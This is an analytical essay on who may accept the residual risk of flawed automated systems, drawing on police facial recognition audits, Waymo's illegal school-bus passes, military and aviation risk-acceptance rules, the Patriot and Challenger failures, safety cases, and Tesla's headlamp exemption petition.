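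Poor images make errors harder for a person to catch. The inspectorate found that some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. If blur has removed the detail that distinguishes two men, a reviewer cannot recover that detail by looking for longer.

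Reviewers may also give the machine's suggestion more weight than it deserves, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer who sees a face at the top of a list, with a high score beside it, may look for similarities and pay less attention to differences. The second reviewer has another reason to agree, because a trained colleague has already confirmed the match.

Suppose the operator and the investigating officer would each accept 20% of wrong candidates if they worked alone. If they judge independently, only 4% of wrong candidates get past both. But if the officer trusts the operator and accepts 80% of the wrong candidates the operator passes on, 16% get through, so the second review catches few of the operator's errors. Police could make the reviews more independent by showing the second reviewer several faces without indicating which one the operator chose.

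Corroboration relies on evidence other than the face, such as a record that the candidate was in prison on the day of the offence. The software and both reviewers compare the same two pictures, so corroboration can expose an error that all three have missed. It probably provides more protection than the second look.

### What inspectors found in 2026

The Home Office asked HMICFRS to inspect how police use facial recognition. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published their report in November. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS says that the technology can be a valuable and proportionate tool and that police have taken steps to address the bias. It also says that police need to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

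Inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match. Some less experienced ones did not, nor did they know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Biometric Update reports that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches.

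The Home Office surveyed 779 PND users around the same time. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Biometric Update also reports that about a third of officers either wrongly thought a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users responded, and they may not be typical. Still, the Home Office had cited training as a reason for confidence, and the guidance reissued in 2025 evidently did not reach everyone.

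Audits are supposed to show whether officers follow the rules. Each force has to examine 1% of its facial recognition records. LBC gives the NPCC's figures, which add up to 43, the number of forces in England and Wales:

| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the PND | 2 |
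| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces could therefore show that they had done the audits. Some of the 22 may have done them without sending the paperwork, but the NPCC could not know that. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the data protection regulator separately found Greater Manchester Police had no policy for using the PND and had not defined who did what.

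Inspectors also found custody photographs that police should have deleted but had left available for searches. The people in them face a risk of false matches that they would not face if police had followed their own retention rules.

The inspectorate said it "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had led to a wrongful arrest. Up to November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, cites two earlier wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. One man spent nine hours in custody and another had to go to court. The group's statement does not establish that either case came from a PND search or from the bias in the PND software.

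The lack of reported cases offers little reassurance because the inspectorate found that forces kept inconsistent records of what happened after each match. Many could not tell how much the searches contributed to their investigations. An officer who questions the wrong man and then drops the matter may leave no record that facial recognition was involved. The number of people questioned after a false match is also unknown, and being questioned is a harm even if no arrest follows.

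The evidence undermines part of the case for returning to the lower threshold, the claim that officers carry out the review every time. It does not show that the review failed to contain the bias.

### When staff learn to ignore an error

A person can also compensate for a defect informally. Suppose a licence-plate reader keeps reporting a resident's car as stolen because it confuses a letter with a digit. The control-room staff soon memorise the plate and ignore the alert. This safeguard works, but it exists only in their memories, so a new colleague on the night shift may send a patrol to stop the resident at gunpoint, and the neighbouring town's staff may never have heard of the problem.

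Ignoring the alert also creates a false negative, because staff may dismiss a correct alert out of habit when a thief drives past in the car that really is on the list. A written exception that requires someone to compare the plate, make and colour would handle both false and correct alerts better.

### Testing the reviewers

A developer who relies on human review can test that review much as they would test software. The National Physical Laboratory's searches already contain suitable material. At a threshold of 0.70, more than 1,200 of the 3,914 searches without a true match returned a wrong face. Trained operators who aren't told which pairs are which could judge these mismatched pairs mixed with correct ones. Without the correct pairs, an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

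If operators reviewed 300 independent wrong candidates and accepted none, the rule of three would support a claim that they accept no more than about 1% of wrong candidates. Police would need 300 such candidates, spread over many operators, for each group whose rate they wanted to report separately.

Such a test would still measure how people behave when they know they are being tested. To find out how they normally behave, a force could add unannounced test searches to routine work and stop each one before anyone acted on the result. Three hundred test searches would be just over 1% of a month's searches nationally. The force could then see how many wrong candidates the operator passed on and how often the investigating officer asked for corroboration.

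These tests would measure the share of wrong candidates that officers reject, which the police's argument lacks. If officers rejected nearly all of them in every group, the decision to lower the threshold would look much better. If they rejected only half, police could raise the threshold, or keep it low only for the most serious crimes and require written corroboration before any arrest.

### A new algorithm and a planned regulator

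The Home Office has bought a replacement for the Cognitec software. In December 2025, it said the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance" and that operational tests would begin early in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published in November 2026, called the algorithm "highly accurate and without bias" and said forces could start using it in 2027. The algorithm is Idemia's MBSS, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

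The December wording is more careful because it limits the claim to certain settings. If forces again complain of too few leads and the NPCC again lowers the threshold, the claim may not hold for the new software at that setting. The Cognitec software also showed no significant difference in false positives at 0.85.

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. By the middle of 2027, it wants every force to have a policy on retrospective facial recognition and the College of Policing, which sets police training, to have reviewed its courses. By the end of 2027, it wants the NPCC to define what data forces must collect about their searches, and the Home Office to have the new national system running with mandatory training.

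The government also plans a law, following a public consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for organisations that use facial recognition, and a single independent regulator to take over the work of the existing overseers. The regulator could monitor compliance, enforce standards and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Ministers intend to make these changes through the Police Reform Bill, and a code of practice would set out the detailed rules.

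The plan would require rigorous independent testing of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. The November announcement does not mention testing the officers who review the results. Unless the code of practice adds this requirement, a force could meet the testing rules and still not know how many of the software's errors its officers catch.

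## Who may accept the remaining risk, and for how long

Suppose the police tested their reviewers and found that the reviewers reject 95% of the wrong faces the software returns. Somebody would still have to decide whether missing the other 5% is tolerable, and more testing cannot settle that. Accepting those misses would also expose everyone whose custody photograph is on file to a risk they did not choose.

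Someone with the data and skill to measure a risk may not have the authority to accept it. Release forms often fail to distinguish measuring a risk from accepting it. A test engineer who writes "residual risk: acceptable" may mean that the risk she measured fell below a limit her management set, or she may have set the limit herself. Police chiefs were deciding how much risk to accept when they lowered the match threshold again.

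Accepting a risk also does not make it ethically acceptable. A company, a market or even a majority may accept a technology because the people at risk lack information or alternatives. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper on autonomous robots, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) take this distinction between acceptance and acceptability from the philosopher Behnam Taebi.

### Four standards that can disagree

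British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents, so a safeguard that costs slightly more than it saves is still compulsory. British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable regardless of cost.

A second standard requires a new system to be no worse than the one it replaces. French railway engineers use a version that compares the two systems overall, so the new one may be worse in one respect if it is better in another.

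Developers of driverless cars usually compare them with human drivers, and the result depends on which humans they choose. An average of all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo used a stricter comparison after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But Waymo apparently assumed that the human would have started at the same speed. A careful driver might have gone slower past a double-parked car outside a school, and NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave there.

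ISO 14971 allows a medical device manufacturer to justify a risk above its own limits by arguing that the benefit outweighs the risk, but only if the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce the risk further.

In a hypothetical example, a town replaces its night buses with driverless ones that sometimes fail to detect wheelchair users in heavy rain. In a year, the new buses cause five serious injuries, one of them because of this defect. The old buses, with professional drivers, caused four over the same distance, and average motorists would cause ten. A heated sensor cover would remove the defect. The town values preventing a serious injury at £300,000.

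| Standard | Release without the cover, if it costs £30,000 a year | Release without the cover, if it costs £30 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Fails | Passes |
| No worse than the old buses | Fails | Fails |
| Safer than average motorists | Passes | Passes |
| Benefit outweighs risk, under ISO 14971's conditions | Fails, because the town can practicably reduce the risk | Depends on the value of the service |

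The last entry is a matter of judgement. If the old buses stopped at midnight and the driverless ones run until dawn, hospital cleaners can now get home, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth one serious injury a year. The developer should choose the standard before the test, because a developer who has already seen the results can usually find a standard that the system passes.

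### "It is safer on average"

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped in Austin, Texas, to let children on or off. On 20 November, the city's school district, Austin ISD, sent Waymo a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to the district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

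Waymo believed that a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's broader claim that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and adds that two independent analyses support the view that its cars are safer.

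To get from "safer on average" to "this defect is acceptable", a developer needs five premises:

1. Over the same driving, the system causes less harm than human drivers.
2. The figures behind that comparison include the harm the defect will do.
3. If the system stopped, human drivers would do its driving.
4. Only the total harm matters, whoever suffers it.
5. The developer has no better option than running the system with the defect.

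Waymo's record is good evidence for the claim of less harm, but it is more doubtful that the record reflects the defect. Waymo traced the behaviour to software it deployed widely in mid-September 2025, and its cars had already passed 100 million miles in July, so most of the record comes from software without this fault. The assumption that human drivers would take over these trips is roughly right, though some passengers would take a bus or stay at home.

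The claim that only totals matter is a moral one, and the people harmed may differ from those who benefit. Van Lier and colleagues argue that even a low risk can be unfair if all of it falls on a few people, and that whether it is justified depends partly on who has the power to accept it. In Austin, the two groups overlap, because children also cross roads and benefit from cars that hit fewer pedestrians. In the invented town, wheelchair users bear the extra risk while other passengers get most of the benefit.

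The argument most often fails on its last premise, that the only alternative to running the system is stopping it. The developer could usually repair the defect or restrict the service instead. If the repair costs £30,000, the system's good average performance does not justify skipping it.

Suspending a driverless fleet can also lead to injuries. Suppose human drivers cause one serious injury every 5 million miles and driverless cars cause a tenth as many over the same distance. Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. If human drivers took over all those miles, each week of suspension would cause about 0.36 extra serious injuries, or roughly one every three weeks.

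The district asked for a much smaller pause, covering only Austin during bus hours. If a tenth of the fleet's miles are in Austin and a quarter of those fall within bus hours, human drivers would drive those 50,000 miles a week instead and cause about 0.009 extra serious injuries a week. The district was recording 1.5 illegal passes a week, so the pause would reduce total harm only if more than about one pass in 170 seriously injured a child. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 passes and no collisions. That is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 12% per pass, so the record was too short to show which side was right about total harm.

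*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND modeling study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, found that releasing driverless cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. This is a strong argument against holding back the whole technology for years, but a much weaker one against a two-week repair or a few hours off the road each day.

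### Who signs

The US Department of Defense assigns the decision by rank. Its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and combines the ratings into a risk level. Slides from NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, list who had to accept each level before the military exposed anyone to the hazard:

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Formal agreement of the users' representative |
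|---|---|---|
| High | Component Acquisition Executive, who heads procurement for a whole service | Required |
| Serious | An official at Program Executive Officer level, who oversees several programmes | Required |
| Medium or low | Program Manager | Not required |

Under the standard's usual matrix, a defect that could kill someone is a serious risk if its probability is "remote" and a high risk if it is "occasional". A team can therefore keep the decision away from the top official by rating the probability one step lower. If testers have seen the defect twice, few people could prove the rating wrong, which is one reason for outside assessors to check it.

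The users' representative takes part throughout the system's life, according to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a guide to military procurement that quotes the standard. The representative speaks for the forces that will operate the system and can refuse on their behalf, but civilians living beside the test range have no such representative.

Two internal bodies at Waymo handled the school-bus problem, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Field Safety Committee ordered a software fix on 30 October and began studying the comparative risk. On 2 December, the Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. The school district could complain to Waymo and regulators, but nobody needed its agreement.

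Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable", as van Lier and colleagues observe. But because it requires both judgements, a provider cannot rely on a good average alone. The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, which is closer to ALARP than to a comparison with humans.

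These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as police face searches, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars mostly fall outside Article 9 because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

### A tracking error that grew by the hour

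On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traces the failure to a known error in how the computer handled time.

After the radar first detected a missile, the software predicted where it would appear next and processed only that region, called the range gate. The prediction used the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit approximation lost about a ten-millionth of a second at every count.

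| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.03 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.07 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.34 s | 687 m |

On 11 February, the Army office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed other users did not run the system for so long. The designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours at one site.

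The office corrected the error and released new software on 16 February, but it never did the simple calculation of when the error would become dangerous. The shift grows in proportion to time and reaches 20% after 8 hours, so it reaches 50%, the point at which the Patriot loses its target, after 20 hours. On 21 February, the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. On the night of the attack, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and the new software arrived the next day.

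GAO describes no formal decision to accept the risk. Officials relied on an assumption about how people used the system but never turned it into an instruction. A usable acceptance could have consisted of three short conditions: operators must restart the system at least every eight hours, they must report any battery that runs longer, and the permission ends when the new software arrives.

Restarting the system reset its clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. Twelve restarts in 100 hours would have taken at most 18 minutes in total, and because six batteries protected Dhahran, their crews might have been able to take turns restarting. Accurate tracking would have made an interception possible, though not guaranteed.

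The instruction to restart is a condition, the report of a longer run is a trigger for review, and the arrival of the software is an expiry. An acceptance needs all three because the facts behind it change. For example, a defect expected to injure one person every 30 years in a fleet of 100 cars will injure one person a year in a fleet of 3,000 with the same software. Sensible triggers for review therefore include fleet size, a new city, a software update and an unexpected incident.

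US military policy already works partly in this way. According to NDIA, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment, so one hazard may need several acceptances. If later evidence shows a risk is higher than the official believed, somebody has to accept the new level. A presentation by Forbes (2015) on Air Force policy says that if a risk rises to high for aircraft already in service, the fleet stays on the ground until the Component Acquisition Executive accepts it.

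The rule makes stopping the default, which gives people who want to keep flying a reason to produce evidence quickly. It can also ground useful aircraft while paperwork is waiting to be signed, and in a war people could die as a result. A developer can reduce this risk by reserving automatic stops for severe hazards and only tightening restrictions when the acceptance of a minor hazard lapses.

### When is a fix proven?

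If acceptance of the risk ends when a fix arrives, someone has to decide whether the fix works. Waymo's school-bus recall shows how hard that decision can be.

Waymo says its cars detected the buses and stopped or slowed. Then a new method of predicting what other vehicles would do led the software to treat the car as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to get out of the way. The fault was in prediction and planning, but a developer would have the same problem proving that it had repaired a perception defect.

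| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First pass that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates its cars |
| 1 December | A car passes a bus that had been signalling for nearly a minute |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more passes in Austin |
| 25 March | Another pass in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate |

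The school district complained in November that five passes had happened after Waymo assured it that updates were in place. Those passes were weak evidence against the fix because the cars may still have had the old software. The district's videos ended on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the rollout continued until the 17th.

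The pass on 1 December has no such explanation, and the one on 12 January apparently had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's point that people do this too.

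"Fixed" can therefore mean that the update removed the fault Waymo's engineers diagnosed, or that the cars stopped passing buses. The update may have done the first without the second, if cars were also passing buses for other reasons. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had recorded 19 passes by mid-November. Parents care whether cars pass buses, whatever the cause, so an acceptance should end only when the behaviour stops.

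The counts from Austin show how long that takes to establish. Before the update was complete, the district recorded 1.5 passes a week. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports five more by mid-January, bringing the total to 24. Allowing for holidays, those five occurred over about six school weeks, when the old rate would have produced nine. If nothing had improved, there was still about a 12% chance of five or fewer passes, so the early figures were compatible with a partial improvement or none.

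By the rule of three, two school weeks without a pass are enough to rule out the old rate, but it takes 20 to show that the rate has fallen by 90%. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo said in November 2026 it had received no citations since March. That is roughly 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays. If the district's cameras and reporting stayed the same, this is good evidence that something worked.

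It may not have been the November 2025 update. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after the remedy date, and it is still examining why. Citations also undercount passes because they depend on a camera on the bus. Waymo found the first pass through its own monitoring, and that pass never led to a citation. The company says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so its records could settle the matter much faster than the district's.

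Waymo's citations are hard to compare with those of human drivers. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports 24 violations by Waymo and more than 7,000 by all vehicles, but Waymo's cars are a small part of the traffic. It also reports that about 98% of those cited do not get a second citation. Waymo receives the citations for its whole fleet, so it could have got a second one even if no car had repeated the offence. But its cars share software, so Waymo ought to be able to correct all of them after one citation.

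### When survival counts as evidence

None of the 24 passes in Austin led to a collision. NASA had a similar record by January 1986, having flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a crew. On several of them, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals (O-rings) in the joints of the booster rockets. When NASA launched Challenger in cold weather that month, the seals failed and all seven astronauts died.

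In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the Challenger disaster resulted from engineers and managers gradually accepting more risk, more than from managers breaking rules. When engineers first found damage to a booster joint, they recognised it as a departure from the design, analysed it and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety. They recorded the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew and came back. Similar damage on later flights was within what they had already accepted, and worse damage led to another analysis and a wider limit. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

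The process is dangerous because each step looks reasonable and each safe return seems to confirm it. Yet 24 flights without a disaster are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%. NASA came to treat the damaged seals as evidence that the joint could tolerate damage, when they were evidence of a problem.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan had explained the decision to launch by culture instead of power. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. On Perrow's reading, people with authority heard the warning and went ahead. Vaughan replied, in effect, that the engineers' data looked weak by the standards everyone there had learned to apply. If Perrow is right, engineers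 need the power to stop a release. But that may not be enough if Vaughan is right, because the engineers' own sense of what is normal can drift.

Another criticism is that people apply the label "deviance" too readily after an accident. Organisations rightly relax limits as they learn, and nobody calls it deviance when things go well. A fair test is whether the team predicted the result. Suppose engineers understand why a seal erodes and predict how much damage the next flight will cause. If the flight returns safely with that much damage, the result supports their explanation. A safe return doesn't support it if they only widen the limit afterwards to include whatever damage occurred.

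Expiry dates alone would not have prevented this. NASA reviewed the boosters before every flight, and in 1985 it placed a launch constraint on the joint, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Renewing an acceptance does little good if the only requirement is that nothing bad has happened yet. The person who accepts a risk should write down in advance which result would end the acceptance. For the school buses, the rule could have been to take the cars off Austin's roads during bus hours if there was one more pass after 17 November. Under that rule, the cars would have stopped driving during those hours on 1 December.

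## Recording and disclosing a known defect

A rule for when to stop accepting a defect helps only if the people who have to apply it can find it. The engineer who measured the defect may have left by then, so someone has to record the decision and its evidence in enough detail that a person who wasn't involved could disagree with it for a specific reason.

### A record that someone else can test

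This invented record concerns six driverless shuttles that carry people around a hospital site at up to 25 km/h.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Shuttle software 4.2, front camera |
| Defect | The camera misses some pedestrians under open umbrellas |
| Triggering conditions | The umbrella hides the head and shoulders, mostly after dark. Nobody has tested transparent umbrellas |
| Miss rates | With umbrellas after dark: adults 24 of 300 staged crossings (8%), children 45 of 300 (15%). Without umbrellas after dark: 3 of 300 (1%) in each group. A miss means no detection by 13 m |
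| Traced effect | From 25 km/h on a wet road, the shuttle needs 13 m to stop. In closed-loop simulation without lidar, it hit the child in 41 of the 45 crossings that the camera missed |
| Compensating measures | The lidar can trigger the brakes on its own. It detected all 69 dummies that the camera missed under umbrellas, so its miss rate for them is below about 4% (95% confidence). The control room also limits shuttles to 15 km/h in rain after dark, which cuts the stopping distance to about 6 m |
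| Residual risk | Camera and lidar together miss at most about 1 in 150 children under umbrellas after dark |
| Dissent | R. Byrne, test engineer: all lidar tests took place in light rain. Heavy rain may degrade both sensors at once, so the service should stop. Not adopted, because heavy rain after dark occurs for about 10 hours a year |
| Accepted by | J. Marsh, director of operations, 1 March |
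| Valid for | Software 4.2, this site, six shuttles, until 30 September |
| Reopen if | The lidar misses anyone under an umbrella, a shuttle touches a pedestrian, or anyone changes the software, sensors or route |

A reviewer who has never seen the shuttles can find a mistake in this record. The 4% figure combines adults and children, but only 45 of the 69 dummies represented children. Detecting all 45 supports an upper bound of about 6% on the miss rate for children, so camera and lidar together could miss about 1 in 100 children rather than 1 in 150.

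Byrne's objection is more serious, because if heavy rain degrades the lidar, neither figure applies in heavy rain. The director replied that heavy rain is rare, which does not address whether the lidar works in it. The reviewer may still agree with him, but she would do so knowing that he had not answered the objection. If engineers fear the consequences of objecting, the developer can record their objections without naming them.

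### Open problem reports

Aircraft makers already have a form for software problems that they have not fixed by the time of approval. FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), from the US aviation regulator, and EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020), from its European counterpart, give nearly identical guidance. Manufacturers may use another method if it meets the same regulations. The guidance puts each problem in one of at least four classes:

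| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Significant | Could contribute to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or break operating rules |
| Functional | Affects, or could affect, what the equipment does |
| Process | Someone departed from the development process in a way that cannot affect safety or function |
| Life cycle data | A fault in the requirements, documents or other development data |

If a problem fits several classes, the manufacturer must choose the highest. It should fix a significant problem before approval unless it can show that the effect on safety is acceptable, either because of a mitigation or for some other reason.

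The guidance also bars a supplier from relying on a safeguard that another company controls until the supplier has validated it with that company. Under such a rule, a camera supplier would have to check with the car maker before calling a blind spot harmless on the grounds that the car has radar. If a problem might be serious in some installations and not in others, the supplier has to class it as significant. EASA gives the example of a partial loss of engine thrust, which is minor for the engine but may be more serious for the aircraft.

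EASA treats missing evidence just as strictly. If a tester skips part of a test, EASA does not allow the developer to classify the omission as a "process" problem, because its effect on safety is still undetermined. The omission belongs in one of the two higher classes. A shuttle developer following this rule could not treat the missing tests in heavy rain as a paperwork problem.

The manufacturer then summarises each open problem in terms that the affected companies can understand. The summary includes the conditions in which the problem occurs, any operating restrictions and any known relationship with other open problems. Related problems are included because two defects that are tolerable separately can be dangerous together, such as a camera that misses umbrellas and a lidar that fails in heavy rain.

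The form has no fields for error rates by subgroup, dissenting views or the result that would reopen the decision. Error rates matter less for conventional software, where a defect usually causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. But a learned detector may miss one child in seven under conditions that look identical, so a description of the conditions alone gives readers little idea of the risk.

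### Unresolved anomalies in medical devices

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, asks manufacturers for a list of unresolved software anomalies. Its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets out what to submit. *Unresolved Anomalies*, a guide to the list by the consultancy Innolitics, says each entry needs a reason, based on safety and security risk, for leaving the anomaly uncorrected.

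In the final guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers for more detail about how they discovered an anomaly and what caused it, according to BioWorld's *FDA's final guidance for device software functions tightens requirements for anomalies*. How a defect was found is worth including in any record, because if a customer found a defect that the developer's tests should have caught, those tests may have missed others.

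Some of this information also reaches users, because Innolitics advises manufacturers to put any workaround in the instructions for use. If software misplaces the edge of a tumour in blurred scans, the instructions can tell the radiologist to repeat any blurred scan. This form of human review works only if radiologists notice the blur.

Innolitics also allows manufacturers to combine related bug reports into one entry. This can reveal that ten trivial-looking reports share a cause, but a careless grouping could hide a serious trigger among harmless ones.

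### Safety cases and defeaters

A list of defects does not show whether the whole system is safe enough. To argue that it is, developers can write a safety case, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat as one type of assurance case. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them in a hierarchy. For example, the claim that the shuttles will rarely hit anyone under an umbrella might rest on two smaller claims, that the camera or the lidar detects nearly everyone and that the shuttle stops in time once either sensor detects someone. Tests would support each of the smaller claims.

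Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a strong case should be indefeasible, which roughly means that no further information is likely to overturn it. To get there, people search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail, and record what they find. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An example is a log of a shuttle that did not brake for a woman with an umbrella.
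- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, which may still be true. Byrne's point about light rain is an example.

A team can resolve a doubt or accept it, and a reviewer needs to know which it did. Suppose another engineer suspects that the lidar was detecting metal umbrella frames instead of people. The team repeats the 69 crossings with plastic frames, and the lidar detects every dummy. This resolves the doubt about frames, because the lidar would probably have missed some dummies if the engineer had been right. But the team has only accepted Byrne's doubt, since nobody has tested the lidar in heavy rain.

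If the team marks both doubts "closed", the reviewer should look for work done after each one was raised, and ask what the team would have seen if the doubt had been correct. The team could accept Byrne's doubt because heavy rain is rare, but that would not resolve it. The team could also narrow the claim by stopping the service in heavy rain. The doubt would then no longer apply, but the case would need evidence that the control room recognises heavy rain in time.

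Under the aviation guidance, a problem is "resolved" once the manufacturer has corrected or fully mitigated it and verified the result, and "closed" only after a formal review has confirmed this. A problem that the manufacturer merely tolerates stays open.

Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why a safety case for learned perception is likely to contain accepted doubts. Traditional assurance requires near-complete understanding of the critical components, and they consider this infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to guard the learned component with simpler systems, but concede that a guard for a self-driving car often needs learned perception itself.

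Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the contractor had handed over the aircraft's safety case with about 40% of the hazards still open and had not made this clear to the customer. If the first page had given the number of open hazards, it would have been hard to overlook.

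### Asking NHTSA to excuse a recall

In the US, a vehicle manufacturer that finds a safety defect, or a failure to meet a federal safety standard (a "noncompliance"), must normally notify owners and repair the vehicles for free. Under Part 556 of the federal vehicle regulations, it can petition the regulator, NHTSA, for an exemption on the ground that the problem is inconsequential to safety. NHTSA, rather than the manufacturer, then decides whether that claim is right.

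The Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for exemption* (2025) gives the manufacturer 30 days to petition after making its finding. NHTSA publishes the petition's arguments and invites public comment. The manufacturer must persuade NHTSA, which calls this burden "substantial and difficult to meet" when the standard concerns performance and not just labelling.

A successful petition excuses the manufacturer from notifying owners and repairing their vehicles, but dealers still may not sell noncompliant vehicles they have in stock, according to the Federal Register's *FCA US LLC; Receipt of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2024).

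General Motors won such an exemption in 2013 for an error in a dashboard indicator. NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC, Grant of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2013) lists the vehicle models. NHTSA accepted that the error did not affect the system that classifies the front-seat occupant or prevent the airbag from deploying correctly. GM could show that the fault affected only the display, which is a stronger argument than saying that a sensing fault is small.

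### Tesla's headlights

In January 2024, Canada's transport ministry told Tesla that a Model 3 headlamp had failed a brightness test. The low beam sent too much light upwards, exceeding the 125-candela limit in the zone that starts 10 degrees above the horizontal. Tesla decided on a recall in March and petitioned for an exemption in April. The public could examine Tesla's arguments for the exemption, which resemble those developers make for minor perception defects, although the headlamp defect did not involve perception.

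The supplier had tested 25 left and 25 right lamps, and the brightest measured 230.1 candela. NHTSA (2026) sets out Tesla's arguments and the objections to them:

| Tesla's argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| The extra light misses the road and everyone's line of sight | Rain, fog and snow can scatter it into a veil of glare, which the limit is meant to prevent |
| Two cars passed a glare test designed for adaptive headlights | The test measures direct glare, and Tesla ran one of its eight scenarios, on a straight, dry road under a clear sky |
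| The lamps reach 230.1 candela at most | Fifty lamps are too few to establish the maximum |
| Tesla knows of no complaints or injuries | Dazzled drivers look away and rarely identify the car or the cause |

One member of the public raised most of these objections, and NHTSA agreed with that person's analysis. A simple calculation supports the point about the sample. If the 25 right-hand lamps tested were typical, another one has a 1 in 26 chance of being brighter than all of them. If each of the 19,917 cars then affected had a right-hand lamp of this type, the lamps on about 770 of them would exceed Tesla's "maximum".

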